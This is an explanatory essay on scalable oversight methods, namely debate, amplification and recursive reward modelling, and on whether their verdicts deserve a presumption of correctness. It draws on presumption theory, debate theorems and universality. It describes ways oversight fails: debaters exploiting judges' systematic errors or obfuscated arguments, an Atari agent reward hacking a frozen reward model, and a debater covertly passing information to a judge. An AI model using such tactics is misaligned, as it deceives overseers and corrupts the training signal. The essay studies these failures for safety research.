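# Whether verdicts from AI debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling should be presumed correct

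## How the three methods reach a verdict, and what it means to presume one correct

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work the supervisor could not reliably check unaided. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are three methods for it, all set out in papers from 2018. In each method a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, gets help from AI systems and then gives a verdict on which answer is right, or on whether a proposed answer is right. Presuming the verdict correct means acting on it unless a good enough reason for doubt turns up. People other than the judge could instead treat it as one clue among several, or ignore it until somebody confirms it by other means.

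Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system whether quantitative easing worked. (Quantitative easing is a central bank's purchase of bonds with newly created money, meant to lower long-term interest rates.) The system produces a hundred-page report with its own statistical analysis, concluding that the purchases cut unemployment by about one percentage point. An official has a week to accept or reject that conclusion, but she could not have written the report and cannot recheck every calculation in it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses nearly the same task, a hundred-page summary of the evidence on quantitative easing, as its example of an answer too long to show a judge in full.

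Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by who or what can judge performance. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. They class economic policy as "beyond human scale". One could wait some years to see how the economy grew, but feedback that slow is of little use for training. The official's report belongs in the same class as economic policy. Whether to presume a verdict correct matters only where no mechanical check, such as a computer-checked proof, can settle the answer.

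### Debate

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing".

In a debate over the ministry's report, one debater defends the conclusion and the other, the critic, argues that the bond purchases had no measurable effect. The debaters show the official small parts of the text as they need them, so she does not read all hundred pages. The critic points to a table on page 61 and objects that the estimate depends on leaving out 2009. The defender replies that a footnote gives the estimate with 2009 included, and that it is almost the same. The critic must now attack the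 footnote or give up. After a few more turns, the dispute has narrowed to a question such as whether two numbers on one page agree, which the official can check herself.

The debaters do not list every consideration for and against. A debater who abandons one argument for another loses, and one successful attack on an opponent's argument is enough to win, even if the opponent's other arguments stand. The official therefore sees only one path through an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments. The whole tree is the reason the conclusion is right or wrong, but nobody could go through all of it. Irving and colleagues hope that one path, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree. They compare the official to an amateur who watches professionals play Go and cannot assess the moves but can count the score at the end. Their hope rests on their central claim that it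 is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support this claim with a proof that honest play can win when the players are perfect and the judge is an idealised algorithm.

Strictly speaking, the official's verdict is about who did better in one exchange. Inferring from it that the report's conclusion is right is a further step, and that step can fail. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this failure debate error, which it defines as the deviation between a debate's outcome and the true answer.

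Two rules soften this a little. Nobody has to argue for a falsehood, since both debaters may open with the same answer. A debater may also plead ignorance, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward that plea if the debater can show that the question is too hard to settle in the turns available. An official who hears a successful plea learns that the debate has given her no answer about quantitative easing to presume correct, which is much better than a confident mistake. Irving and colleagues admit, though, that designers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time but might not notice a case where a debater should have done so and did not.

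### Amplification and HCH

Amplification has no opponent. Instead, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones that AI assistants answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes this procedure as Amp(M), in which a human answers a question with access to a model M.

In amplification, the official breaks the question "Does the evidence in this report support its conclusion?" into subquestions for an assistant instead of answering it directly. She first asks which estimates the conclusion rests on. After seeing the reply, she asks whether the estimate on page 61 still holds when 2009 is added back, and then whether a tax cut in the same year could explain the fall in unemployment. She may read short passages herself. After a set number of subquestions, she composes her answer from the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar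 question, about the risks in a hundred-page design document. They hope a person can keep splitting such a question until each piece depends only on an isolated fact from the text.

So far this is ordinary delegation. The training is what makes it a method for supervising stronger systems:

1. The person answers sampled questions with the assistant's help, and the experimenters record each subquestion, each subanswer and the final answer.
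2. A second model learns from these records to predict how the person picks subquestions and combines the replies.
3. That second model takes the person's place and, together with the assistant, answers many more questions.
4. The assistant learns to give, in one step, the answers that this combined system reached in several.

The four processes run in parallel. At the start the assistant's replies are random and the person must rely on her own knowledge, so the assistant learns only the simple answers she can give alone. Once it can handle simple questions, she can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and the assistant learns those in turn. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the result approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of the person. Training discards the tree of subquestions along the way, and the finished model may reach its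 answers by quite different steps. Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in the person's place. They acknowledge that this does not show whether people can split up interesting real questions.

The idealised limit of amplification is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, the official can put questions to a machine that replies exactly as she would if she had such a machine herself. She is in effect consulting a copy of herself, who consults further copies, and so on without end. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano calls this the best precisely specified model available of a human's enlightened judgment, but also a problematic one. Nobody could build HCH, but it defines what amplification is meant to approximate, which is the verdict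 the official would reach on the report with endless patience and endless help from people just like her. That verdict can still be wrong, because if every copy of her misreads a certain kind of statistic, HCH will misread it too.

During training, the official and her assistants reach the verdict together; afterwards, a model trained to answer as they would gives it alone. The verdict is about the conclusion itself, so it is more direct than the outcome of a debate. But it is conditional, because the official has taken most of the pieces on trust, although she can vouch for how they fit together. One argument for trusting them is called universality, roughly the idea that the amplified overseer could know whatever the supervised model knows.

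According to Christiano and colleagues, the main difference between amplification and debate is that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate a debater with an answer to defend does. An independent copy has less reason to slant its reply towards one side, but amplification has no opponent to look for subquestions that were missed. To address this, Irving and colleagues suggest training the system that generates subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would make amplification much more like debate.

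### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds recursive reward modelling on a simpler technique. A person gives feedback on what an AI system does, a second model (the reward model) learns from that feedback what the person wants, and the system trains to earn a high score from the reward model. This works as long as the person can tell good results from bad. When a task is too hard for the person to judge alone, the recursive version uses AI systems trained this way on easier tasks to help the person evaluate the system learning the harder one. That system can later help with a still harder task.

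One of the paper's examples is an AI system that runs experiments and writes them up as a research paper. A second system checks whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the write-up is clear, novel and faithful to the results. For the ministry's report, one helper might rerun the regressions, another might compare each citation with the work it cites, and a third might summarise chapters. People trained each helper by rating its work, which they could do because each job is narrower than writing the report. The official then uses the helpers' findings to grade the report.

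Her grade is the verdict, and it measures the report against everything she wanted from it. A clear, well-organised report with a mistaken central estimate might still earn a respectable grade. Presuming anything on the basis of the grade therefore requires knowing whether she was grading correctness.

Recursive reward modelling assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, since a bare "yes, it worked" may be as hard to check as to work out. The assumption holds again if the user also demands an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. In that respect, the hundred pages help the official as well as burden her. Leike and colleagues also warn that if she divides up the evaluation so that no helper looks at some aspect of the report, a system training for high grades may push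 that aspect in any direction. They leave open whether early helpers' small mistakes grow larger at later stages or whether training can reduce them.

The paper describes recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. At each level, the official does less of the evaluation herself and leaves more of the details to systems she has come to trust.

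### What the methods have to beat

Experimenters compare these methods with two simpler arrangements. In unaided judgement, the official rules on the report without help. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Consultancy is the more informative comparison for debate because it also gives the official an articulate adviser who knows more than she does. If debate does better, the improvement comes from the opponent and not just from the extra information. Consultancy is also what most people do with AI today when they ask a system to defend its own work.

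Any such comparison needs questions with a known right answer, the ground truth, and a judge who is weaker than the systems she is judging. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that an advantage in knowledge stands in for an advantage in reasoning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) does this by showing only the debaters the full story that a question is about. The researchers make them argue for the right answer exactly half of the time. The official's position is harder than that of the judges in such experiments, because she may both know less than the systems and reason less well, and there is no known right answer against which to check a verdict on quantitative easing.

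### What a presumption is

Few of the researchers who write about these methods use the word "presumption". They ask whether a method is accurate, or safe, or worth training on. The word is useful because it has an exact sense, which the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit worked out in *On Presumption* (1983). Her formula is

Pres(P, Q)

where P is the triggering fact and Q the presumed fact. Mendonca, in *Presunciones*, a Spanish essay on presumptions in law, gives the rule behind the formula in full. In English it runs: given that p is the case, proceed as if q were true, unless or until there are sufficient reasons to believe that q is not the case. For the official, p might be "a debate held under these rules ended in favour of the report" and q "the report's conclusion is right".

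The rule governs action. Ullmann-Margalit writes that such rules are concerned "not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them" (quoted in Godden and Walton, 2007, *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*). Mendonca points out that a person can therefore accept a proposition, in the sense of using it as a premise, without believing it, and even while believing it false. The official could plan next year's budget on the assumption that quantitative easing worked while privately doubting that it did.

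Presuming a verdict correct is different from counting it as evidence. If the verdict is evidence, the official adds it to everything else she knows. It might raise her confidence from 60 to 75 per cent, but she can still decide that 75 is too low to act on, and she doesn't have to explain why. If the verdict is presumed correct, anyone who wants to hold off has to give a reason. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop and logician with whom Godden and Walton begin their history of the idea, insisted that a presumption determines who must make the case and is not "a preponderance of probability" in favour of a claim. Some later writers use the word more loosely, for any claim supported by a good but defeasible argument. On Ullmann-Margalit's stricter account, the rule is for people who have to decide, such as the official, who has a week, and not for an academic economist who reads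 the transcript of the debate and can suspend judgement for as long as she likes.

The budget must assume something about quantitative easing, which is one reason to have a rule. But as Godden and Walton report, Ullmann-Margalit saw that the need to settle a matter doesn't show which way to settle it, so it can't explain why the rule should favour the verdict over its opposite. A presumption needs a further justification, which she thought could be epistemic, moral or procedural.

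The obvious epistemic ground for presuming a verdict correct is that verdicts of its kind are usually right, which would need support from theory or measured error rates. A moral ground can come from one kind of error being more harmful than the other. Courts presume an accused person innocent because convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty, whatever share of defendants are guilty. This ground can easily count against the official's verdict. If acting on a false report would do far more harm than shelving a true one, that is a reason to presume the report wrong until somebody shows otherwise.

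Law also shows that a presumption can have a limited effect. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the standard rule for civil cases in US federal courts, the party a presumption disfavours must produce evidence against the presumed fact, but the burden of persuading the court stays with the party who had it originally. An evidence textbook on vLex illustrates this kind of rule with a letter. Proof that the letter was mailed establishes that the addressee received it, unless the addressee offers evidence that it never arrived. In that case, the sender must prove receipt in the usual way.

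A presumption built on this model would require the official's sceptical colleagues to produce something specific against the verdict. Once they had, those who want to act on the report would have to argue for it on its merits. Godden and Walton make the general point that defeating a presumption restores the original burden of proof but does not refute the claim.

Even a rule this modest helps the side it favours. Criticising an earlier theory of Walton's, Godden and Walton remark that if presuming a claim is no more burdensome than assuming it but brings all the benefit of asserting it, a shrewd arguer will presume as much as possible, and a shrewd opponent will refuse every presumption. The official has similar reason to ask why a verdict should be presumed correct. In the same survey, Godden and Walton credit the philosopher Nicholas Rescher with extending the presumption in favour of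 the senses to telescopes, calculating machines and reference works. An AI, unlike a telescope, is trained to win over the person who uses it, so a verdict reached with its help is a less natural addition to that list than it might seem.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason that cancels a presumption. In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher John Pollock held that every prima facie reason creates a defeasible presumption in favour of its conclusion. He distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the usual link between the grounds and the conclusion holds in this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the stock example of undercutting, in which something looks red but all the light in the room is red. The red light makes the thing's appearance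 uninformative about its colour, but gives no reason to think it is some other colour, since red things look red in red light too.

Suppose the debate went in favour of the report, but a week later the statistics office publishes corrected figures showing that unemployment did not fall. The corrected figures are a rebutting defeater. Suppose instead the official learns that a technical fault kept the critic from ever seeing the data appendix. The report may still be sound, but the critic's failure to find an error in the data now gives her almost no reason to trust the data, so the verdict is undercut.

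Undercutting matters more here than the legal comparison suggests. Ullmann-Margalit's rule, as Mendonca gives it, mentions only reasons to believe that the presumed fact is false. The official will seldom find such reasons on her own; if she could, she would probably not have needed the debate. But she can find out how the debate was run, what the debaters could see, and how judges like her have done on questions of this type. If only proof of error could defeat the presumption, she would hardly ever have grounds to set it aside. Some undercutting defeaters also affect many cases at once. If a certain kind of statistical argument regularly misleads judges, every verdict that depended on one is in doubt, and little of the presumption remains for reports of that kind.

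### One verdict, or thousands used as rewards

The discussion so far has assumed an official with one report and one verdict, but the three methods were designed mainly for training, in which an AI system learns from thousands of verdicts. Irving and colleagues point out that the system doesn't need to debate after training and can simply state its answer. They also expect human time to run short, so that a model trained to predict human rulings would judge most of the training debates. The official's report could therefore come from a "debate-trained" system without anyone having debated it. If she presumes it correct, she is relying on what the system learned from earlier verdicts on other questions, and a model may have given most of those verdicts.

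Errors have different effects when a verdict informs a single decision and when it is used to train a system. Suppose judges wrongly approve one report in twenty, and all of these mistakes involve surveys with missing respondents. For a single decision, a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong may be tolerable. In training, the system gets approval for flawed reports whenever they draw on such surveys, so it has an incentive to use them more often, and the share of bad reports can climb well above one in twenty. The same number of random mistakes would not teach the system to favour any particular kind of report. Irving and colleagues similarly observe that plain supervised learning can clean unsystematic errors out of its training data but cannot otherwise go beyond that data.

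Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Leike and colleagues reproduce a clear case from Atari games, in which experimenters froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. Continued human feedback during training can correct such loopholes as they appear, but only if the humans notice them, which is hard to do in the official's field.

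The clause that makes a presumption tolerable, "unless or until there are sufficient reasons", also gives less protection in training. The official can spend a week asking others about her one verdict before she settles on it, but nobody checks thousands of training verdicts for defeaters, though an audit of a sample might find an undercutting defeater for a whole class of them. She can also stop relying on a verdict as soon as she learns that the critic lacked the data appendix. When a problem like that is found in a verdict already used as a reward, the verdict has already changed the model, and undoing the change may mean training the model again.

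## The case from the rules of debate: honest play should win

The official might presume a verdict correct because of how debate is designed. If the rules make honesty the winning strategy, strong opponents will argue honestly. She could then trust a verdict because of the process that produced it, before anyone has measured how often such verdicts are right. The same reasoning would apply to training, since each verdict would reward honest play. Irving and colleagues made this case first, and Irving later strengthened it with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and others.

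### Why a lie should be hard to defend

The 2018 paper's central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which its example of counting prime numbers illustrates most clearly. In a small version, Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. Whenever Bob challenges her total for a range, the rules say she must state how many of those primes are in each half of that range.

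| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice has now committed herself to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins.

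Alice could not get rid of the error in her opening number. If a total is too high, at least one of its parts is too high, so each division leaves an error in a smaller range, until her claim about a single number is wrong. The judge checks that each division adds up and then tests one of the sixteen numbers. If Alice had said six and divided it truthfully, every challenge open to Bob would have ended at a true statement.

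Doubling the range adds only one division. A debate about all numbers of up to 100 binary digits takes 100 divisions and ends with one number to test. By contrast, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for the exact count would need roughly 2^50 steps, about a thousand trillion. Similarly, a false headline figure in the official's report would have to rest on a false estimate or a bad inference, and a false estimate would have to rest on a further error, down to one she can check on a single page.

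The judge doesn't have to count the primes in a huge range, but Bob does, because he must know which half contains the error before he can challenge it. Irving and colleagues also call their central claim empirical, meaning it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### The theorem

To prove a general result, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that takes the question and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 (yes) or 0 (no). H must be fast enough to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. If the running time grew exponentially, each extra symbol in the question would multiply the work.

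"AI safety via debate" uses the choice of a holiday to show what a second debater adds. Alice names a destination x and Bob names a rival y. If Alice has chosen the best place, she wins against any rival, and if she hasn't, Bob can name a better one. So a judge who can only compare two destinations can still find the best of thousands. In symbols, Alice's choice wins if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀.

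The theorem covers debates whose number of turns grows polynomially with the question. For any problem L in a class called PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H with which optimal play gives the right answer:

q ∈ L ⇔ ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The left side means that the correct answer to q is yes, and the right side means that the debater arguing for yes can win whatever the opponent replies. The proof takes two lines because it is a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form.

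PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse memory but not time, so a small memory can support an extremely long calculation. Examples include playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited, and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps if the description of its state stays small. Without debaters, the same judge could settle only problems that are quick to solve, or, with one adviser and no opponent, problems whose solutions are quick to check.

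Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, the only limit could be the ability of the AI systems, not that of the judge. But in the theorem, the theorist can choose the judge, H, to suit the problem, while the official has only the abilities she already has. Irving and colleagues infer that a judge above some threshold of competence is good enough, but they leave open whether people reach it.

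Irving and colleagues do give a reason to think the threshold might be low. Suppose two debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but one denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can see who is wrong. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and it should, since a judge who doesn't know the terms cannot notice when a term's meaning changes.

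A 1992 theorem shows that a judge can verify answers to any problem in PSPACE with a single AI and no opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain why theorists still add a second AI. The single-AI theorem works for exactly specified mathematical problems, but it fails once the calculation includes calls to a black box, such as a person's opinion on whether a study is flawed. If the answer depends on thousands of such opinions, one AI could misreport any of them, and the judge would have to check them all. An opponent can point out the false one. The debate theorem therefore still holds when human judgement is included, but Chen and colleagues note that it requires two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives to debate, one of which must be truthful.

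### What honesty costs the honest side

The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. That could hide a fatal problem, because an honest debater who needs a thousand years to find the lie can't win in practice. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits how much computation the honest debater needs. Its debates are "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do much work.

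Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes a plan in ordinary language: find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, then run the statistics. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later essay on the same work, reduces the basic protocol to three moves:

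1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, predicting what a person would say wherever the plan calls for judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, using at most one human judgement.

If the plan takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, little more than doing the task would take. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the plan is. The honest debater wins within both bounds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, which gives an exact meaning to the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

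People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for judgements that vary. Alice might state a probability of 3/4 that a rater would find a clear flaw in some study. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4. In this version, the honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5. A single verdict would be weak support for a presumption of correctness, but debaters can repeat the debate, and a majority over about 65 repetitions would be right 95 per cent of the time.

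The number of judgements can be constant and still be very large. It depends on K, a measure of how far small shifts in human opinion can move the final answer. When K is 1, the protocol with its published constants needs about 20 million answers for a single disputed step. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the task, which matters for theory, but nobody could run the protocol as written with human raters.

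The guarantee also covers only work that a person could have checked by reading the complete record. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* concedes that an AI may reach an answer in few steps by using rules of thumb learned from vast amounts of data, while the same reasoning in steps that people can judge would be too long to write out. The natural remedy is to break down only the disputed step, then a step within that one, and so on. But this is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know there is an error and neither can find it.

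### How little the judge has to read

The official has a week, so it matters how much of a debate she must read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the debate query complexity of a problem f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide every debate about f correctly. (A bit is a single 0 or 1.) Their main result is

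PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

where n is the length of the input in bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with one addition: for each input length, the computer also gets a fixed crib sheet of polynomial size. O(log n) means at most some fixed multiple of the logarithm of n, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of bits to the judge's reading. Any problem that debate can settle efficiently, it can settle with this little reading.

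A related bound shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates, each with two inputs, computes the answer. Then

DQC(f) ≤ log(s) + 3

Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits. The judge then reads three more bits, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of a billion gates, the total is about 33 bits.

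Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries. That is closer to a minimum than to a typical number, since they also prove that about 20 is the fewest possible when the answer depends on every bit. If checking the debate took a circuit of n³ gates, their method would use about 63 queries. Both numbers are tiny, but they count only what the judge reads. They leave out how hard it is to judge and how much the debaters write, and Alice still has to list a billion gate values. The debaters in this model again have unlimited computing power, and whether the number of queries would stay logarithmic without it is an open problem.

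### From winning the debate to being right

The official's question, whether bond purchases cut unemployment, is about the world rather than an algorithm H. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for the result of a debate game to be trusted as an answer about the world. It uses M for the full computation, which is the whole tree of arguments and counterarguments, with a simulated human judge ruling at the end of every path. Trust in a debate then rests on two claims, that the debate gives the same or nearly the same result as M and that M gives true answers.

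In its online version of the paper, UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) explains that the approach is indirect because nobody can check the system's answers against the truth, but people can at least ask whether the debate reproduces a process they have reason to trust.

An experiment in the 2018 paper suggests how one claim can hold while the other fails. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. They then made it the judge of a debate in which one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, each revealing three pixels. Both players could search through possible moves with full access to the judge, so their play was close to optimal. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. The liar won the rest, often through the same confusions,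 such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Better play would probably not have changed those results, because the classifier misclassified the digit from the six pixels revealed.

The two claims need different things to be true.

| | The debate matches the full computation | The full computation gives true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal play | Both debaters play at or near their best, and are about equally strong | Nothing, since the full tree already contains every reply |
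| Judge's answers at the leaves | Debaters can predict them, and the judge answers each leaf as the full computation would | They are true, apart from errors that average out |
| Form of the question | It divides into steps that a judge can check, and small errors in the parts do not change the answer | Good arguments lead to the true answer and cannot support a false one |

Equal strength is the easiest of these to arrange, since the same model can play both sides. Optimal play is harder, because a winning honest strategy can exist without training ever finding it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a model in which debaters must learn from verdicts how the judge decides. It constructs problems on which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.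 These problems are artificial and may have little bearing on language models, but they show that trained debaters won't necessarily be honest even if honesty is a winning strategy.

The debate can match the full computation as long as the judge is predictable, even if her answers are wrong. If she misreads a certain kind of table and both debaters know it, the debate and the full computation can reach the same wrong answer. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out during training but worries about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues find that errors in the worst places can multiply a learner's mistakes: on some problems where it would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k.

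The form of the question also matters. Suppose the official would accept a statistical assumption if most published papers supported it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) work through such a case in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. If there is no such majority but Alice claims that two thirds of the papers are sound and supportive, at least a quarter of the ones she counts must be bad, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she claims only 50 out of 99, a single bad paper overturns the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50. Their rules let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

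Even a stable argument may not lead to the truth. UK AISI notes that people know some truths only from long experience with similar cases, as when a forecaster senses a recession but can't lay out the reasons in steps. An argument for a false conclusion can also look valid if a word changes meaning along the way. "Unemployment" might mean the headline rate in one subclaim and long-term joblessness in another. A judge who sees only one leaf would miss the switch, and running the full computation would not expose it if every judge sees only a leaf.

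### What the theorem would license

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) come close to stating a presumption. They would have users trust Alice's output after training unless Bob points out a flaw, so Bob's objection acts as the defeater. An official who instead accepts an answer from a trained system that no longer debates must also assume that it answers as it would if an opponent were ready to object.

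The theorems support trust in an answer, but not in everything the official comes to believe while hearing the arguments for it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can often win in several ways and choose the one that serves some other aim. In their model, Alice slightly adjusts the probabilities she reports, within the judge's tolerance, to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter without losing the debate. The official might rightly accept that the purchases cut unemployment and still form a biased view of whether to buy more bonds next year.

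It also matters whether a guarantee covers each question or only the average. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guarantees few errors across a distribution of questions, which may be enough for someone training a model. The official has only one report, so the protocol of Li and colleagues suits her better. It makes honesty the best strategy on every question that divides into sufficiently stable parts.

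If the assumptions about play, the judge and the question held, Ullmann-Margalit's form of presumption would apply as follows. When a debate ends in favour of an answer, under rules with a proved guarantee that covers the question, the official would presume that the full computation would give the same answer. This would follow with certainty in the versions with fixed human judgements, and with whatever probability the repetitions secure where judgements vary. To presume that the answer is true, she would also need the claim that the full computation gives true answers, which no theorem about the game can establish. Her doubts would therefore concern the assumptions, and evidence that any of them failed in her case, such as a critic much weaker than the defender, would undercut the presumption.

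## The case from an overseer who knows what the model knows: amplification and recursive reward modelling

The official has reason to trust a debate's outcome because an opponent was ready to attack every weak point. Amplification has no opponent, so Paul Christiano offers a different reason, which is that the overseer, meaning the official together with all the AI help she can use, should know everything relevant that the supervised system knows. If the system that wrote the report had found that the main estimate collapses when 2009 is left out, the overseer would know that too and would mark the report down.

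If a system is asked to write an original story and copies most of it from one obscure novel, a reader who has never seen the novel will reward the copying, but an overseer who knows what the system drew on will not. Christiano generalises this into an argument about training. The overseer scores each possible action by how good it estimates the action to be, and the system chooses the one with the highest score. Anyone who trusts the overseer's estimates above the system's must then expect the chosen action to be the best available. The argument assumes that the system keeps behaving as it did in training, and it depends heavily on what it means to trust one set of estimates above another.

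### Defining "better informed"

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to make this exact. He writes A for a system that answers questions, such as the amplified official, and C for the computation that A has to understand. We can find out what A believes by asking it, but C may not answer questions, or may not answer honestly. Christiano therefore counts every belief that some reasonable interpretation would ascribe to C. For example, we can infer what a pawn is worth to a chess program from how it trades pawns for time.

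One might want A to be more accurate than C about every quantity, but no system could manage that, since even learning a true fact moves some estimates the wrong way. Christiano instead compares the two from a third standpoint. Let it belong to the minister, who has to act on the official's verdict. The overseer's beliefs E₁ dominate the system's beliefs E₂ from the minister's standpoint E if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

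for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ.

X can be any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as next year's unemployment rate, or a variable that equals 1 if the report is right and 0 if it is wrong. E[X] is the minister's best estimate of X, and E₁[X] is the overseer's. Φ is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the minister's estimate of X once she has learned Φ, and the right side is what she then expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the two sides are always equal, nothing she could learn about the overseer and the system would make her depart from the overseer's view.

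A property is "nice" if it is simple to define and "open in the product topology", which means roughly that knowing a few of the estimates to within some margin is enough to establish it. The restriction is meant to avoid paradoxes when X is itself about the forecasts, as in "the overseer's estimate of X is below one half".

For example, two forecasters estimate the chance that unemployment will fall next quarter. The first sees new orders and firms' hiring plans, while the second sees only new orders. The four combinations of orders and plans are equally likely, and the first forecaster gives the correct chance for each.

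| New orders | Hiring plans | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 90% | 60% |
| Up | Down | 30% | 60% |
| Down | Up | 70% | 40% |
| Down | Down | 10% | 40% |

The minister sees neither indicator but knows how both forecasters work. If she hears that the first says 30 per cent and the second 60, she should believe 30. She shouldn't average the two, because the second forecaster's optimism comes from orders, which the first has already taken into account. Now suppose she learns only that the second forecaster is more hopeful than the first. That leaves the second and fourth rows, so her estimate becomes 20 per cent. The first forecaster, who dominates the second, also averages 20 per cent over those rows, while the second averages 50.

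This fails if the second forecaster gets an early look at tax receipts. If it announces 80 per cent where orders alone would justify 60, the minister can infer that receipts were strong, and she should estimate more than the first forecaster's 30. The first forecaster may still be more accurate on average, but it no longer dominates, because the second has information that the first lacks.

Christiano calls A "ascription universal" if it dominates every computation C in this way. No fixed system could do this, so he lets A grow with C and, in the practical version, look inside C. The official's helpers, for example, might train alongside the system they examine or consult the data it learned from. Christiano considers several candidates, including debate and versions of HCH, and thinks none of the practical ones is plausibly universal without further mechanisms. So far, nobody has shown that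 any of these methods meets this standard.

### Experts, gurus and powers of attorney

Philosophers have studied the same relation between people and their advisers. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes two forms of complete deference. You treat a weather forecaster as an expert if you adopt whatever probability she has:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

P is your own probability, P′ is hers and H is a hypothesis such as rain tomorrow. You treat her as a guru if you adopt the probability she would have if she also knew what you know, written here as K:

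P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | K)

In Elga's example, you have secretly been seeding the clouds, and a forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. You should believe the chance of rain she would give if she knew about the seeding.

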